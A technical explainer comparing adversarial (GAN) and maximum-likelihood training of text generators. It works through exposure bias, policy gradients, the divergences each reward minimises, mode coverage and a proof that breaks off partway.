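# Text GANs and maximum-likelihood language models: mode coverage, realism beyond the references, and training stability

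## How the two kinds of text generator are trained

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can write by drawing words from those probabilities one after another. Developers train nearly all such models by maximum likelihood (MLE), adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the training text the highest possible probability. In adversarial training, one network (the generator) writes text, a second (the discriminator) estimates how likely each piece is to be real, and developers adjust the generator's parameters so that its text scores higher. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced adversarial training in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on images. A text generative adversarial network (text GAN) applies it to language.

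### A probability for every next token

Both methods mostly work on the same kind of network, the autoregressive model. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

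Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the text and $\theta$ denotes the parameters. If there is a prompt, it comes before the text, and every factor is also conditioned on it.

Suppose a training set pairs photo descriptions with captions. One prompt is "Caption a photo of a dog catching a frisbee on a beach", and its recorded caption, called the reference, is "A dog catches a frisbee on the beach." Suppose also that after "A dog" the model gives "catches" a probability of 0.2, "a" 0.5 and "frisbee" 0.4, each given the words before it. The three tokens together then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04.

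Products of many small numbers are awkward, so training uses logarithms. The cross-entropy loss, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it, is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

For the three tokens above, the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 3.22. It would be zero if the model gave each token a probability of 1. Lowering this loss over the whole training set is the same as raising the likelihood of the data, so "cross-entropy training" and MLE are the same thing. "Supervised fine-tuning" usually means the same training on prompts and answers, after a broader first round of training. When a stronger model wrote the answers, it is called sequence-level distillation. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation, describes that version as simple, stable and the standard baseline.

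In the loss, the factor for "frisbee" uses the real prefix, "A dog catches a", regardless of what the model would have written there. This is called teacher forcing, which Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

During generation, the model has no real prefix, so it draws each token given the ones it has already drawn. A temperature setting divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) sampled from a model they had trained by MLE on news. At a temperature of 2.0 the syntax was broken, at 0.7 the sentences were fluent and varied, and at zero the model repeated a single sentence about a company's share price.

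### Exposure bias

In training, the model continues real text, but in use it continues its own. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model draws an unlucky token and has now written "A dog catches a beach". No caption in the training data starts like that, so training did not prepare the model to recover. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that such early mistakes can grow quickly, because each one takes the model further from its training data.

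Their remedy was to choose at random, at each position during training, whether to feed in the real previous token or one from the model, using the model's tokens more often as training went on. On a set of captioned images, this raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions in runs of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. Always feeding in the model's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the scheme. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the training target for the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to repeat the word.

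A text GAN avoids the mismatch because its generator trains on text that it has sampled itself. This was the main argument for building text GANs. However, Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was less of a problem in practice than the complications of adversarial training.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks against each other in a game with a single value. For text it reads

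$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D_\phi(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log(1-D_\phi(x))\big]$$

$D_\phi(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text $x$ is real, and $\phi$ is its parameters. The first average is over real text and the second is over generated text. Training the discriminator raises the value by moving its scores towards 1 on real text and 0 on generated text. Training the generator lowers the value by producing text that the discriminator scores higher, which changes only the second term. The two kinds of update alternate. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game reaches equilibrium when the generator matches the distribution of real text exactly and the discriminator assigns 1/2 to every text.

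In an image GAN, the discriminator's score changes smoothly with every pixel, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel, and the chain rule converts these adjustments into updates to the generator's parameters. This method fails for text because sampled words are discrete. If the probability of "catches" rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the same random draw almost always produces the same word and therefore the same score. The gradient that reaches the generator is zero, as Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) note in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*. Adjusting the word itself would not help either, because a slightly changed word probably matches nothing in the vocabulary, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe in *SeqGAN*.

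Kusner and Hernández-Lobato got round this by replacing each sampled word with a smooth blend of words, mostly one and a little of the others, through which gradients can pass. They tried it on strings of up to twelve characters from a toy grammar of sums and products, and some of the output came close to the training data. Yu and colleagues instead borrowed the policy gradient from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, and most later text GANs followed them. It rests on one identity:

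$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The left side is $\nabla_\theta$, the direction of change in the parameters that most increases the average reward, which is the direction training follows. Here $R(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, which in the simplest text GAN is the discriminator's score $D_\phi(x)$. On the right, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$ is the direction that makes $x$ more probable, which any autoregressive model can compute for an existing text. Training therefore samples some texts, scores them, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. No gradient has to pass back through the discriminator or the sampling step.

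*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes the policy gradient as right on average but highly variable from sample to sample, and gradients from smooth blends of words as less variable but systematically a little wrong. A standard way to reduce the policy gradient's variability is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that only texts with above-average scores gain probability. A sentence also receives its score only once it is complete, and researchers have found several ways to divide the credit among its words.

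Noise is one reason adversarial training seldom starts from random parameters. Ranzato and colleagues put the typical vocabulary at about 10,000 words and a sentence at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least $10^{40}$ possible sentences. A generator with random parameters would almost never produce one worth rewarding. Yu and colleagues therefore trained their generator by MLE first, then trained the discriminator, and then alternated between the two. Most of their successors did the same. In most experiments, then, the "text GAN" is a maximum-likelihood model with some further adversarial training, and it is compared with a model trained only by MLE.

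### One recorded caption among many good ones

The frisbee photo has one recorded caption, but people would write many others. "By the sea, a dog snatches a frisbee from the air" is just as good, and so is "Good catch!". "A beach catches a dog on the frisbee" is nonsense, though it uses nearly the same words as the reference. All three are off-reference output because they differ from the reference, so off-reference output can be good or bad.

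A maximum-likelihood step on this prompt uses only the recorded caption. It raises that caption's probability and, since probabilities must add up to one, lowers the total probability of all other captions. The loss has no term that distinguishes "Good catch!" from a caption in which the beach catches a dog. Any preference the model has between them comes from its other training examples, where some photos have playful captions and no caption describes a beach catching something. More references help, but even the five captions per picture in the image set that Bengio and colleagues used are a small share of the valid ones.

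An adversarial step works on captions that the generator has written. Suppose it has sampled each of the four once. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator gives a text the score $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_\theta(x))$: its probability in the real data, divided by the sum of that and its probability under the generator. With invented figures for how often people and the generator would write each caption, the scores come out like this:

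| Caption | People write it | Generator writes it | Ideal score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee on the beach. | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| By the sea, a dog snatches a frisbee from the air. | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | +0.41 |
| Good catch! | 10% | 30% | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| A beach catches a dog on the frisbee. | 0% | 10% | 0.00 | −0.39 |

The nonsense caption loses probability because of direct evidence against it, which the maximum-likelihood step could not supply. "Good catch!" loses some too, although nothing is wrong with it, because the generator writes it three times as often as people do. The seaside caption gains the most.

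A real discriminator falls short of this ideal. For this prompt, its training data contain one real caption and a batch of generated ones, which are all labeled "generated" no matter how good they are. It has to learn from other photos that people also write things like "Good catch!". Sampling adds another limit. The generator gets no score for a caption it never writes, so the adversarial step cannot bring that caption back.

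A mode is one kind of output that is common in the real data, such as the plain description or the playful remark. Coverage is the extent to which a model gives probability to all of the modes. If the generator drifted into writing "Good catch!" under every photo, that would be mode collapse. Realism is how hard it is to tell a single caption from one that a person wrote, and "Good catch!" would still be realistic after the collapse. Ian Goodfellow notes in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that complete collapse is rare in practice and partial collapse is common, and that collapse matters less where any one of many acceptable outputs will do. A photo agency captioning a million photos would notice the collapse, though a person captioning one may never do so.

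### From SeqGAN to post-training

Yu and colleagues and Kusner and Hernández-Lobato published the first text GANs in 2016, and a series of variants followed. By 2018 researchers had doubts about the approach. Caccia and colleagues compared the variants with maximum-likelihood (MLE) models over a range of temperatures, and the MLE models did better throughout. In 2019 de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a text GAN without MLE pretraining, and it performed about as well as an MLE model. By then the field was moving to larger networks trained mainly by maximum likelihood, and the adversarial ideas that survived were mostly used for other purposes. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of red teaming, in which one model writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from another.

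Discriminators returned in November 2025, in post-training, the stage after a large model has learned from general text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. After a warm-up by MLE, a discriminator compared the small model's answers with GPT-5-Chat's, and its scores became the rewards for a policy gradient. Several groups built on the idea in 2026:

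- Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied the discriminator's score by the result of an automatic correctness check, so that a bug fix has to pass its tests and also look like a human's.
- Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, kept the model's earlier answers in the discriminator's training data, because a discriminator that trains only on the latest answers can lose track of old failures.
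- Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, dropped the checker and used the discriminator's score as the only reward. On multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, their models matched ones that had trained on exact correctness.

The formulas in these systems closely resemble those from 2014 and 2016, but the networks are thousands of times larger and the generator produces fluent text from the start.

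The choice between the two ways of training depends on coverage, realism and stability. Coverage is whether the model produces plain captions, playful ones and all the other kinds in roughly the same proportions as people do. Realism matters most for captions that differ from the references, which may describe something plausible, such as a dog snatching a frisbee by the sea, or something nonsensical, such as a beach catching a dog. Stability is whether training reaches a good model reliably or only with the right settings and some luck.

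## What each objective rewards when the model cannot fit the data perfectly

A generator that matched the distribution of human text exactly would be optimal under both training methods. Real generators have limited capacity and training data, so some error always remains. The objective determines the kind of error, such as writing things that no person would write or leaving out things that people do write.

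A single step of maximum-likelihood training (MLE) penalises every output except the reference. Critics often say this of MLE in general, but it is mostly wrong over a whole training set, though less so when each context has only one reference.

### How maximum likelihood treats the alternatives

The last layer of a language model gives each token $k$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

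$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss at one position is $-\log q_r$, where $r$ is the reference token. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=q_k-y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative. The reference token's score therefore rises in proportion to $1-q_r$, and every other token's score falls in proportion to that token's current probability.

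Suppose that after "A dog" the model gives "catches" a probability of 0.5, "snatches" 0.4 and "beaches" 0.1, and that the reference has "catches". A step of size 1 raises the score of "catches" by 0.5 and lowers "snatches" by 0.4 and "beaches" by 0.1. "Snatches" makes sense here and "beaches" does not, yet "snatches" loses four times as much because the model rated it more likely. The critics are referring to this step.

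But "snatches" is sometimes the reference. Say that for photos like this one people write "catches" 60% of the time and "snatches" 40% of the time, and never "beaches". Here is what ten such photos do to the scores, if the probabilities stay at their starting values throughout:

| Next word | People write it | Model's probability | Six photos with "catches" | Four photos with "snatches" | Net change in score |
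|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| catches | 60% | 0.5 | +3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| snatches | 40% | 0.4 | −2.4 | +2.4 | 0 |
| beaches | 0% | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The pushes on "snatches" cancel because the model already gives it the right probability. "Beaches" keeps falling because no photo pushes it up. In general, the average derivative for token $k$ is $q_k-p_k$, where $p_k$ is how often people use the token in that context. It is zero exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies.

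*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) gives the same result for a wider family of models, including neural networks with a softmax output layer. Each last-layer parameter in these models corresponds to a feature of the text, such as the presence of a word. The derivative for that parameter is the difference between how often the feature occurs in the model's text and in real text. MLE thus corrects any feature that would help tell the two apart, as a discriminator does.

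The cancellation requires the same context to appear with several different continuations, but long contexts almost never repeat. Like the frisbee photo, each prompt in the datasets that Damani and colleagues used for post-training has only one reference answer. Taken alone, such a prompt gives its reference an observed frequency of 1, so its gradient vanishes only when the model also gives the reference a probability of 1.

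The recorded caption is a random draw from what people would write, so the push it gives the model is noisy but right on average. Other dog photos can also stand in for the ten photos in the table, as long as the network treats similar prompts alike. With few examples and many passes over them, a large network can instead learn each prompt separately. Good alternative captions then lose probability, and nothing restores it. This is ordinary overfitting, which developers usually watch for by measuring the loss on held-out text.

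### What an ideal discriminator computes

From here on, $p(x)$ is the probability of a whole text $x$ in the real data and $q(x)$ is its probability under the generator, both for a given prompt if there is one. The text $x$ contributes the following to the value of the adversarial game:

$$p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose $D(x)$ separately for every text. The contribution is greatest where its derivative, $p/D-q/(1-D)$, is zero, which gives the ideal score from the earlier table of captions:

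$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The quantity on the far right is the density ratio, which is how many times more often people write the text than the generator does. For the seaside caption in that table, it is 0.8/0.2, or 4, the same as 20%/5%. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (Poole, Alemi and colleagues, 2016) describes adversarial training as alternating between estimating this ratio and using the estimate to bring the generator closer to the data. If people and the generator never produce the same text, the ideal discriminator separates real from generated text perfectly (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

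Several newer systems for large models instead train the discriminator on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one real and one generated. The discriminator gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them two at a time, then converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is the real one.

Ma and colleagues worked out the best possible scores. Take two answers, $i$ and $j$. The discriminator meets the pair with $i$ real and $j$ generated with probability $p_i q_j$, and the reverse with probability $p_j q_i$. The best odds it can give are the ratio of these two, so

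$$e^{r_i-r_j}=\frac{p_i\,q_j}{p_j\,q_i}\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}+c$$

The constant $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't affect training because the generator's update compares only answers to the same prompt. The ideal pairwise score is therefore the logarithm of the same density ratio.

The $q$ in this ratio is the distribution of whatever generated text the discriminator trained on. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a teacher model gives one type of answer 80% of the time and another type 20% of the time, and the student model does the reverse. The ideal gap between the discriminator's scores for the two types is log 16, about 2.77. If half of the discriminator's generated examples instead come from an earlier student that gave both types equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The order of the two answers is unchanged, but the scores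 no longer measure the density ratio for the current student.

### How the reward determines the divergence

A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Three of them matter most here, and all use natural logarithms:

- Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is an average over real text. MLE minimises it, since the average MLE loss equals forward KL plus a quantity that depends only on the data.
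- Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, is an average over the generator's text.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m=\frac12(p+q)$. It is $\frac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\frac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)$.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with an ideal discriminator, the value of their game is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4. This is why people often say that GANs minimise Jensen-Shannon divergence. Whether a text GAN does so depends on the reward it uses.

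The generator takes its step while the discriminator is frozen. With a policy gradient the step is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,R(x)\,\nabla\log q(x)=\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla q(x)$$

This step reduces a given divergence if the reward $R(x)$ equals the rate at which the divergence falls as $q(x)$ rises. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average step, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

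With the reward $p/q$, the factor $q$ cancels, leaving $\sum_x p(x)\nabla\log q(x)$, which is the MLE gradient. Che, Li and colleagues (2017) built a text GAN on this fact in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, with $D/(1-D)$ as the reward. They also proved that, given enough samples, an imperfect discriminator still gives a step that reduces forward KL if its scores lie between 1/2 and the ideal value.

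In the other cases, the reward is the negative derivative of the divergence with respect to $q$, up to constants. For reverse KL, the derivative of $q\log(q/p)$ is $\log(q/p)+1$, so the reward is $\log(p/q)$. For Jensen-Shannon, the derivative is $\frac12\log(q/m)$. Since $q/m=2(1-D)$, the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, apart from a constant and a factor of one half. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$, the generator's probability enters only through $m$, and the derivative is $-p/(p+q)=-D$, so the reward is $D$.

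| Reward | With an ideal discriminator | Divergence that the step reduces | Penalty for a missed mode | Penalty for nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D/(1-D)$ | $p/q$ | Forward KL, as in MLE | No limit | Limited |
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | $\log(p/q)$ | Reverse KL | Limited | No limit |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+p/q)$ | Jensen-Shannon | Limited | Limited |
| $D$ | $p/(p+q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$ | Limited | Limited |
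| $\log D$ | $\log\frac{p}{p+q}$ | $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,p)$ | Limited | No limit |

All five are cases of one rule. Many divergences have the form $\sum_x q(x)f(u)$, where $u=p(x)/q(x)$ and $f$ is a convex function. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the matching reward as $u f'(u)-f(u)$. The ideal discriminator is the same for every $f$, so a developer can train one discriminator in the usual way and choose the generator's divergence separately.

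Several familiar systems minimise something other than Jensen-Shannon. The simplest text GAN uses $D$ as its reward and so reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$. The text GAN that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained without MLE pretraining uses $2D-1$, which is the same reward rescaled, but gives a reward for each token. The systems that reward a language model with its Bradley-Terry score take steps to reduce reverse KL, except that they also rescale the rewards within each prompt and penalise drift from a reference model.

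Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the reward $\log D$ because early in training the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, which leaves the original objective almost flat. They wrote that the two versions have the same fixed point. Shannon and colleagues showed that this holds only if the generator can match the data exactly. Otherwise, switching to $\log D$ replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,p)$, which behaves much like reverse KL.

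Damani and colleagues also chose $D$ as the reward for their system, VARL, but they identify its objective as a different divergence, named after Vincze and Le Cam:

$$\Delta(p,q)=\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Substituting the ideal discriminator into the average reward gives $\sum_x q\cdot\frac{p}{p+q}=\frac12-\frac14\Delta$. This correctly describes the game's value, which is the average reward the generator would receive once the discriminator had fully adapted to the generator. It does not describe the step that the generator takes.

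If $q(x)$ rises slightly, the text $x$ becomes more frequent, which adds to the average reward at the rate $D$. An ideal discriminator would also lower its score for $x$, which subtracts at the rate $D(1-D)$. The net rate is $D^2$, so using $D^2$ as the reward with a frozen discriminator would reduce the Le Cam divergence. This matches the Le Cam formula in Shannon (2020), *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*. The policy gradient in VARL includes only the first term, $D$, so its steps reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$.

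Poole and colleagues had made the same substitution in 2016 for the reward $\log D$, and Shannon and colleagues corrected it. For VARL the difference is modest, since both divergences are bounded and reach their minimum only when $q=p$. The practical reasons for choosing $D$ still hold. VARL gives the discriminator's reward only to correct answers, so $\log(p/q)$, which is often negative, would often penalise them. The reward $p/q$ is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so a single unusual sample can dominate an update.

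### Two imperfect models compared

Suppose the captions that people write for a photo fall into three types, A, B and C, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the total. A fourth type is nonsense, which nobody writes. Two models each get this wrong in a different way:

| Caption type | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
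| Nonsense | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Model 1 writes all three real types in the right proportions to one another, but three in ten of its captions are nonsense. Model 2 never writes nonsense, but it has almost dropped type C. The divergences rank them differently:

| Divergence | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (MLE) | 0.357 | 0.429 | Model 1 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.181 | Model 2 |
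| Jensen-Shannon | 0.117 | 0.058 | Model 2 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$ | 0.163 | 0.039 | Model 2 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,p)$ | infinite | 0.033 | Model 2 |

The Le Cam divergence also favours model 2, by 0.192 to 0.353, so the correction to VARL's objective would not change the outcome here.

Forward KL has no term for nonsense, because it averages over text that people write. Model 1's nonsense affects it only indirectly, by taking probability away from the real captions. Model 1 gives each of the three caption types 70% of its proper share, so the ratio $p/q$ is always 1/0.7, and forward KL is log(1/0.7), or 0.357. In model 2, the ratio for type C is 20, which contributes 0.2 × log 20 = 0.599. Types A and B, which model 2 writes too often, subtract 0.170, so its forward KL is 0.429. If model 2 wrote type C 1.5% of the time instead of 1%, its forward KL would fall to 0.352, slightly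 below model 1's.

Reverse KL averages over the model's own captions. Nonsense makes up 30% of model 1's captions but has zero probability in the data, so model 1's reverse KL is infinite. Real data would contain a little nonsense, because people do occasionally write it. If one caption in a million in the data were nonsense, model 1's reverse KL would be about 3.5, still roughly twenty times model 2's.

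Now let model 2 lose type C altogether, with types A and B sharing the probability equally:

| Model 2's share of type C | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.429 | 0.058 | 0.181 |
| 0.1% | 0.882 | 0.072 | 0.217 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.075 | 0.223 |

Each tenfold cut in the probability the model gives type C adds about 0.46 (0.2 × ln 10) to forward KL. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that a single text people write is enough to make forward KL grow without limit as the model's probability for that text approaches zero. In practice a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the MLE loss stays finite, but it can become very large.

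Jensen-Shannon divergence has a limit because it compares $p$ with the average $m$ instead of with $q$. The average is always at least half of $p$, so the ratio $p/m$ cannot exceed 2, and its logarithm cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693, however small $q$ becomes. The same holds for $q/m$, so the divergence is at most log 2, which it reaches only when the two distributions have no text in common. After model 2 has cut type C to 1%, dropping it completely adds only another 0.017 to the divergence.

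The rewards follow the same pattern. For a type C caption from model 2, the ideal value of $p/q$ is 20, $\log(p/q)$ and $-\log(1-D)$ are both 3.0, and $D$ is 0.95. If the model halves its share of type C to 0.5%, $p/q$ doubles to 40, the two logarithmic rewards rise by about 0.7, and $D$ rises to 0.98. Because $D$ cannot exceed 1, it is hardly greater for a caption type that is very rare in the model's output than for one that is moderately rare.

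A model that writes type C 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing none in a batch of 64 samples, and so of earning no reward for it, whereas one in five of the captions used in MLE training is type C. The reward $p/q$ therefore gives the MLE gradient on average, but with far more noise. Che and colleagues recognised that their ratio becomes enormous for texts that people write but the generator almost never does, and that a batch of ordinary size almost never contains such texts. They divided each ratio by the total for the batch to keep training stable, but a typical batch still lacks the samples that make forward KL penalise a missed mode.

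### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. When a model cannot fit the data perfectly, minimising forward KL makes it give some probability to everything in the data, even if some also goes to outputs that almost never occur. Minimising reverse KL makes it concentrate on part of the data, and it may ignore other common kinds of output.

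Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an extreme example of covering, in which a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum must describe the ages of everyone alive. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower value would give that person a probability of zero. This model gives about 17% of its probability to ages of 100 and above, which makes its output easy to tell from real ages. A maximum somewhat below 100 would produce much more convincing ages but leave out a tiny fraction of humanity.

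Shannon and colleagues class Jensen-Shannon as neither covering nor seeking, because it tolerates large errors of both kinds. In the caption example it favours the model that drops a mode. But when Poole and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising Jensen-Shannon gave a wide curve over both peaks, as forward KL did. Reverse KL and the $\log D$ objective gave a narrow curve over the higher peak.

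Shannon and colleagues also tested whether the generator's objective determines the result. They fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two, changing only the generator's objective and training the discriminator on the same loss every time. Each run ended close to the minimum of the divergence that the theory predicts, whether they used an ideal discriminator or a small neural network that learned alongside the generator. The objectives $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$ led to different curves.

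This generator had two parameters, so the test confirms the mathematics without showing how much it matters in a large network. Poole and colleagues also trained a larger GAN on small photographs in ten classes. Strongly mode-seeking objectives gave a narrow range of images with too much green and brown, while mode-covering objectives gave more variety without a visible loss of quality. The most mode-seeking objectives did not produce especially good images. The researchers judged the images by eye, which they warned is an unreliable way to measure quality.

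There is also evidence that the choice of divergence matters less than the theory suggests. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) reports that in most GANs the generator's loss is not a divergence even with an ideal discriminator, and that switching to true divergences brought no benefit. The second finding is stronger evidence than the first, because a loss that is not a divergence can still produce steps that reduce one, as $\log D$ does. Shannon and colleagues themselves examined StyleGAN, a face generator trained with a version of the $\log D$ objective, and found no substantial mode-seeking in the discriminator's scores for real and generated faces.

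Shannon and colleagues did find mode collapse in a smaller network for handwritten digits, which they trained on the reverse-KL objective and which produced almost nothing but the digit 1. The discriminator correctly scored real images of the other nine digits as badly under-represented, but the generator still did not recover. They attributed this to optimisation difficulties combined with a divergence that penalises missed modes only lightly.

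## When the two objectives lead to the same model, and what neither can achieve

The two imperfect caption models came out differently under different divergences because neither could match how people write captions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that this kind of conflict comes mostly from weak models, and that adversarial training on text is an indirect way of raising likelihood.

They measure realism by how well a distinguisher can do. A distinguisher is a function $f$ that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, higher if the text looks generated, so it is a discriminator with its score reversed. Its advantage is its average over the model's text minus its average over real text:

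$$\alpha(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]$$

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect distinguisher has an advantage of 1. A model is hard to distinguish relative to a family of distinguishers if none of them has a large advantage.

### Why the example of human ages goes wrong

In the example of human ages, the maximum-likelihood model gave about 17% of its probability to ages of 100 and above. Almost nobody is that old, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 for those ages and 0 for all others has an advantage of nearly 0.17. This test would fail against a model whose maximum age is below 100.

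A uniform distribution cannot give age 105 a little probability and age 30 a lot. Suppose the model is instead $q(n)\propto e^{-\theta n}$, which falls steadily with age $n$. The maximum-likelihood $\theta$ makes the model's average age equal the real average. If that average is 32, the model still puts about 4.6% of its probability on ages of 100 and above. Adding a second parameter that applies only to those ages corrects this excess, because maximum likelihood then matches the real share of people aged 100 and above as well as the average age.

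Models of this kind are log-linear. They have a list of features $f_1,\dots,f_d$, each with one parameter:

$$q_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\exp\Big(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $Z_\theta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising $\theta_i$ changes $\log q_\theta(x)$ at the rate $f_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_q[f_i]$, where the second term comes from $Z_\theta$. Averaging over real text and reversing the sign gives the derivative of forward KL, which is the difference in feature frequencies from the previous section:

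$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb{E}_q[f_i]-\mathbb{E}_p[f_i]=\alpha(f_i)$$

Each component of the gradient is therefore the advantage of one feature used as a distinguisher. The gradient is zero exactly when no feature distinguishes the model's text from real text. Forward KL is convex in $\theta$, so any such point is a global minimum. A GAN that used these features as its distinguishers and converged would reach the maximum-likelihood model.

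The simplest case is a model that draws every word independently. Maximum likelihood fits it by counting words in the training data. Adversarial training samples sentences from the model, detects that a word such as "the" occurs too rarely, raises its probability, and samples again. Both methods end with the same word frequencies, but counting takes one pass through the data.

A neural network with a softmax output is log-linear only in its last layer. The layers below compute the features, which change during training, so neither the convexity nor the guarantee of a single optimum carries over to the whole network.

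### Folding a distinguisher into the model

For other models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that anyone who can distinguish a model from its training data can also improve its likelihood. Suppose $f$ has an advantage of at least $a$, measured against a training sample $S$. Define a new model that gives less probability to the texts that look generated:

$$q'(x)=\frac{q(x)\,e^{-af(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x q(x)\,e^{-af(x)}$$

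Its average log-loss on $S$ is lower than the old model's by at least $a^2/2$. The proof takes four steps:

1. The loss falls by the average of $\log q'(x)-\log q(x)$ over the sample, which is $-a\,\mathbb{E}_S[f]-\log Z$.
2. Adding and subtracting $a\,\mathbb{E}_q[f]$ turns this into $a\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_S[f]\big)-\big(a\,\mathbb{E}_q[f]+\log Z\big)$. The first part is at least $a^2$.
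3. Since $\log Z\le Z-1$ and $Z=\mathbb{E}_q[e^{-af}]$, the second part is at most $\mathbb{E}_q[af+e^{-af}-1]$.
4. For any $r\ge 0$, $r+e^{-r}-1\le r^2/2$. As $f$ never exceeds 1, the second part is at most $a^2/2$, which leaves a gain of at least $a^2/2$.

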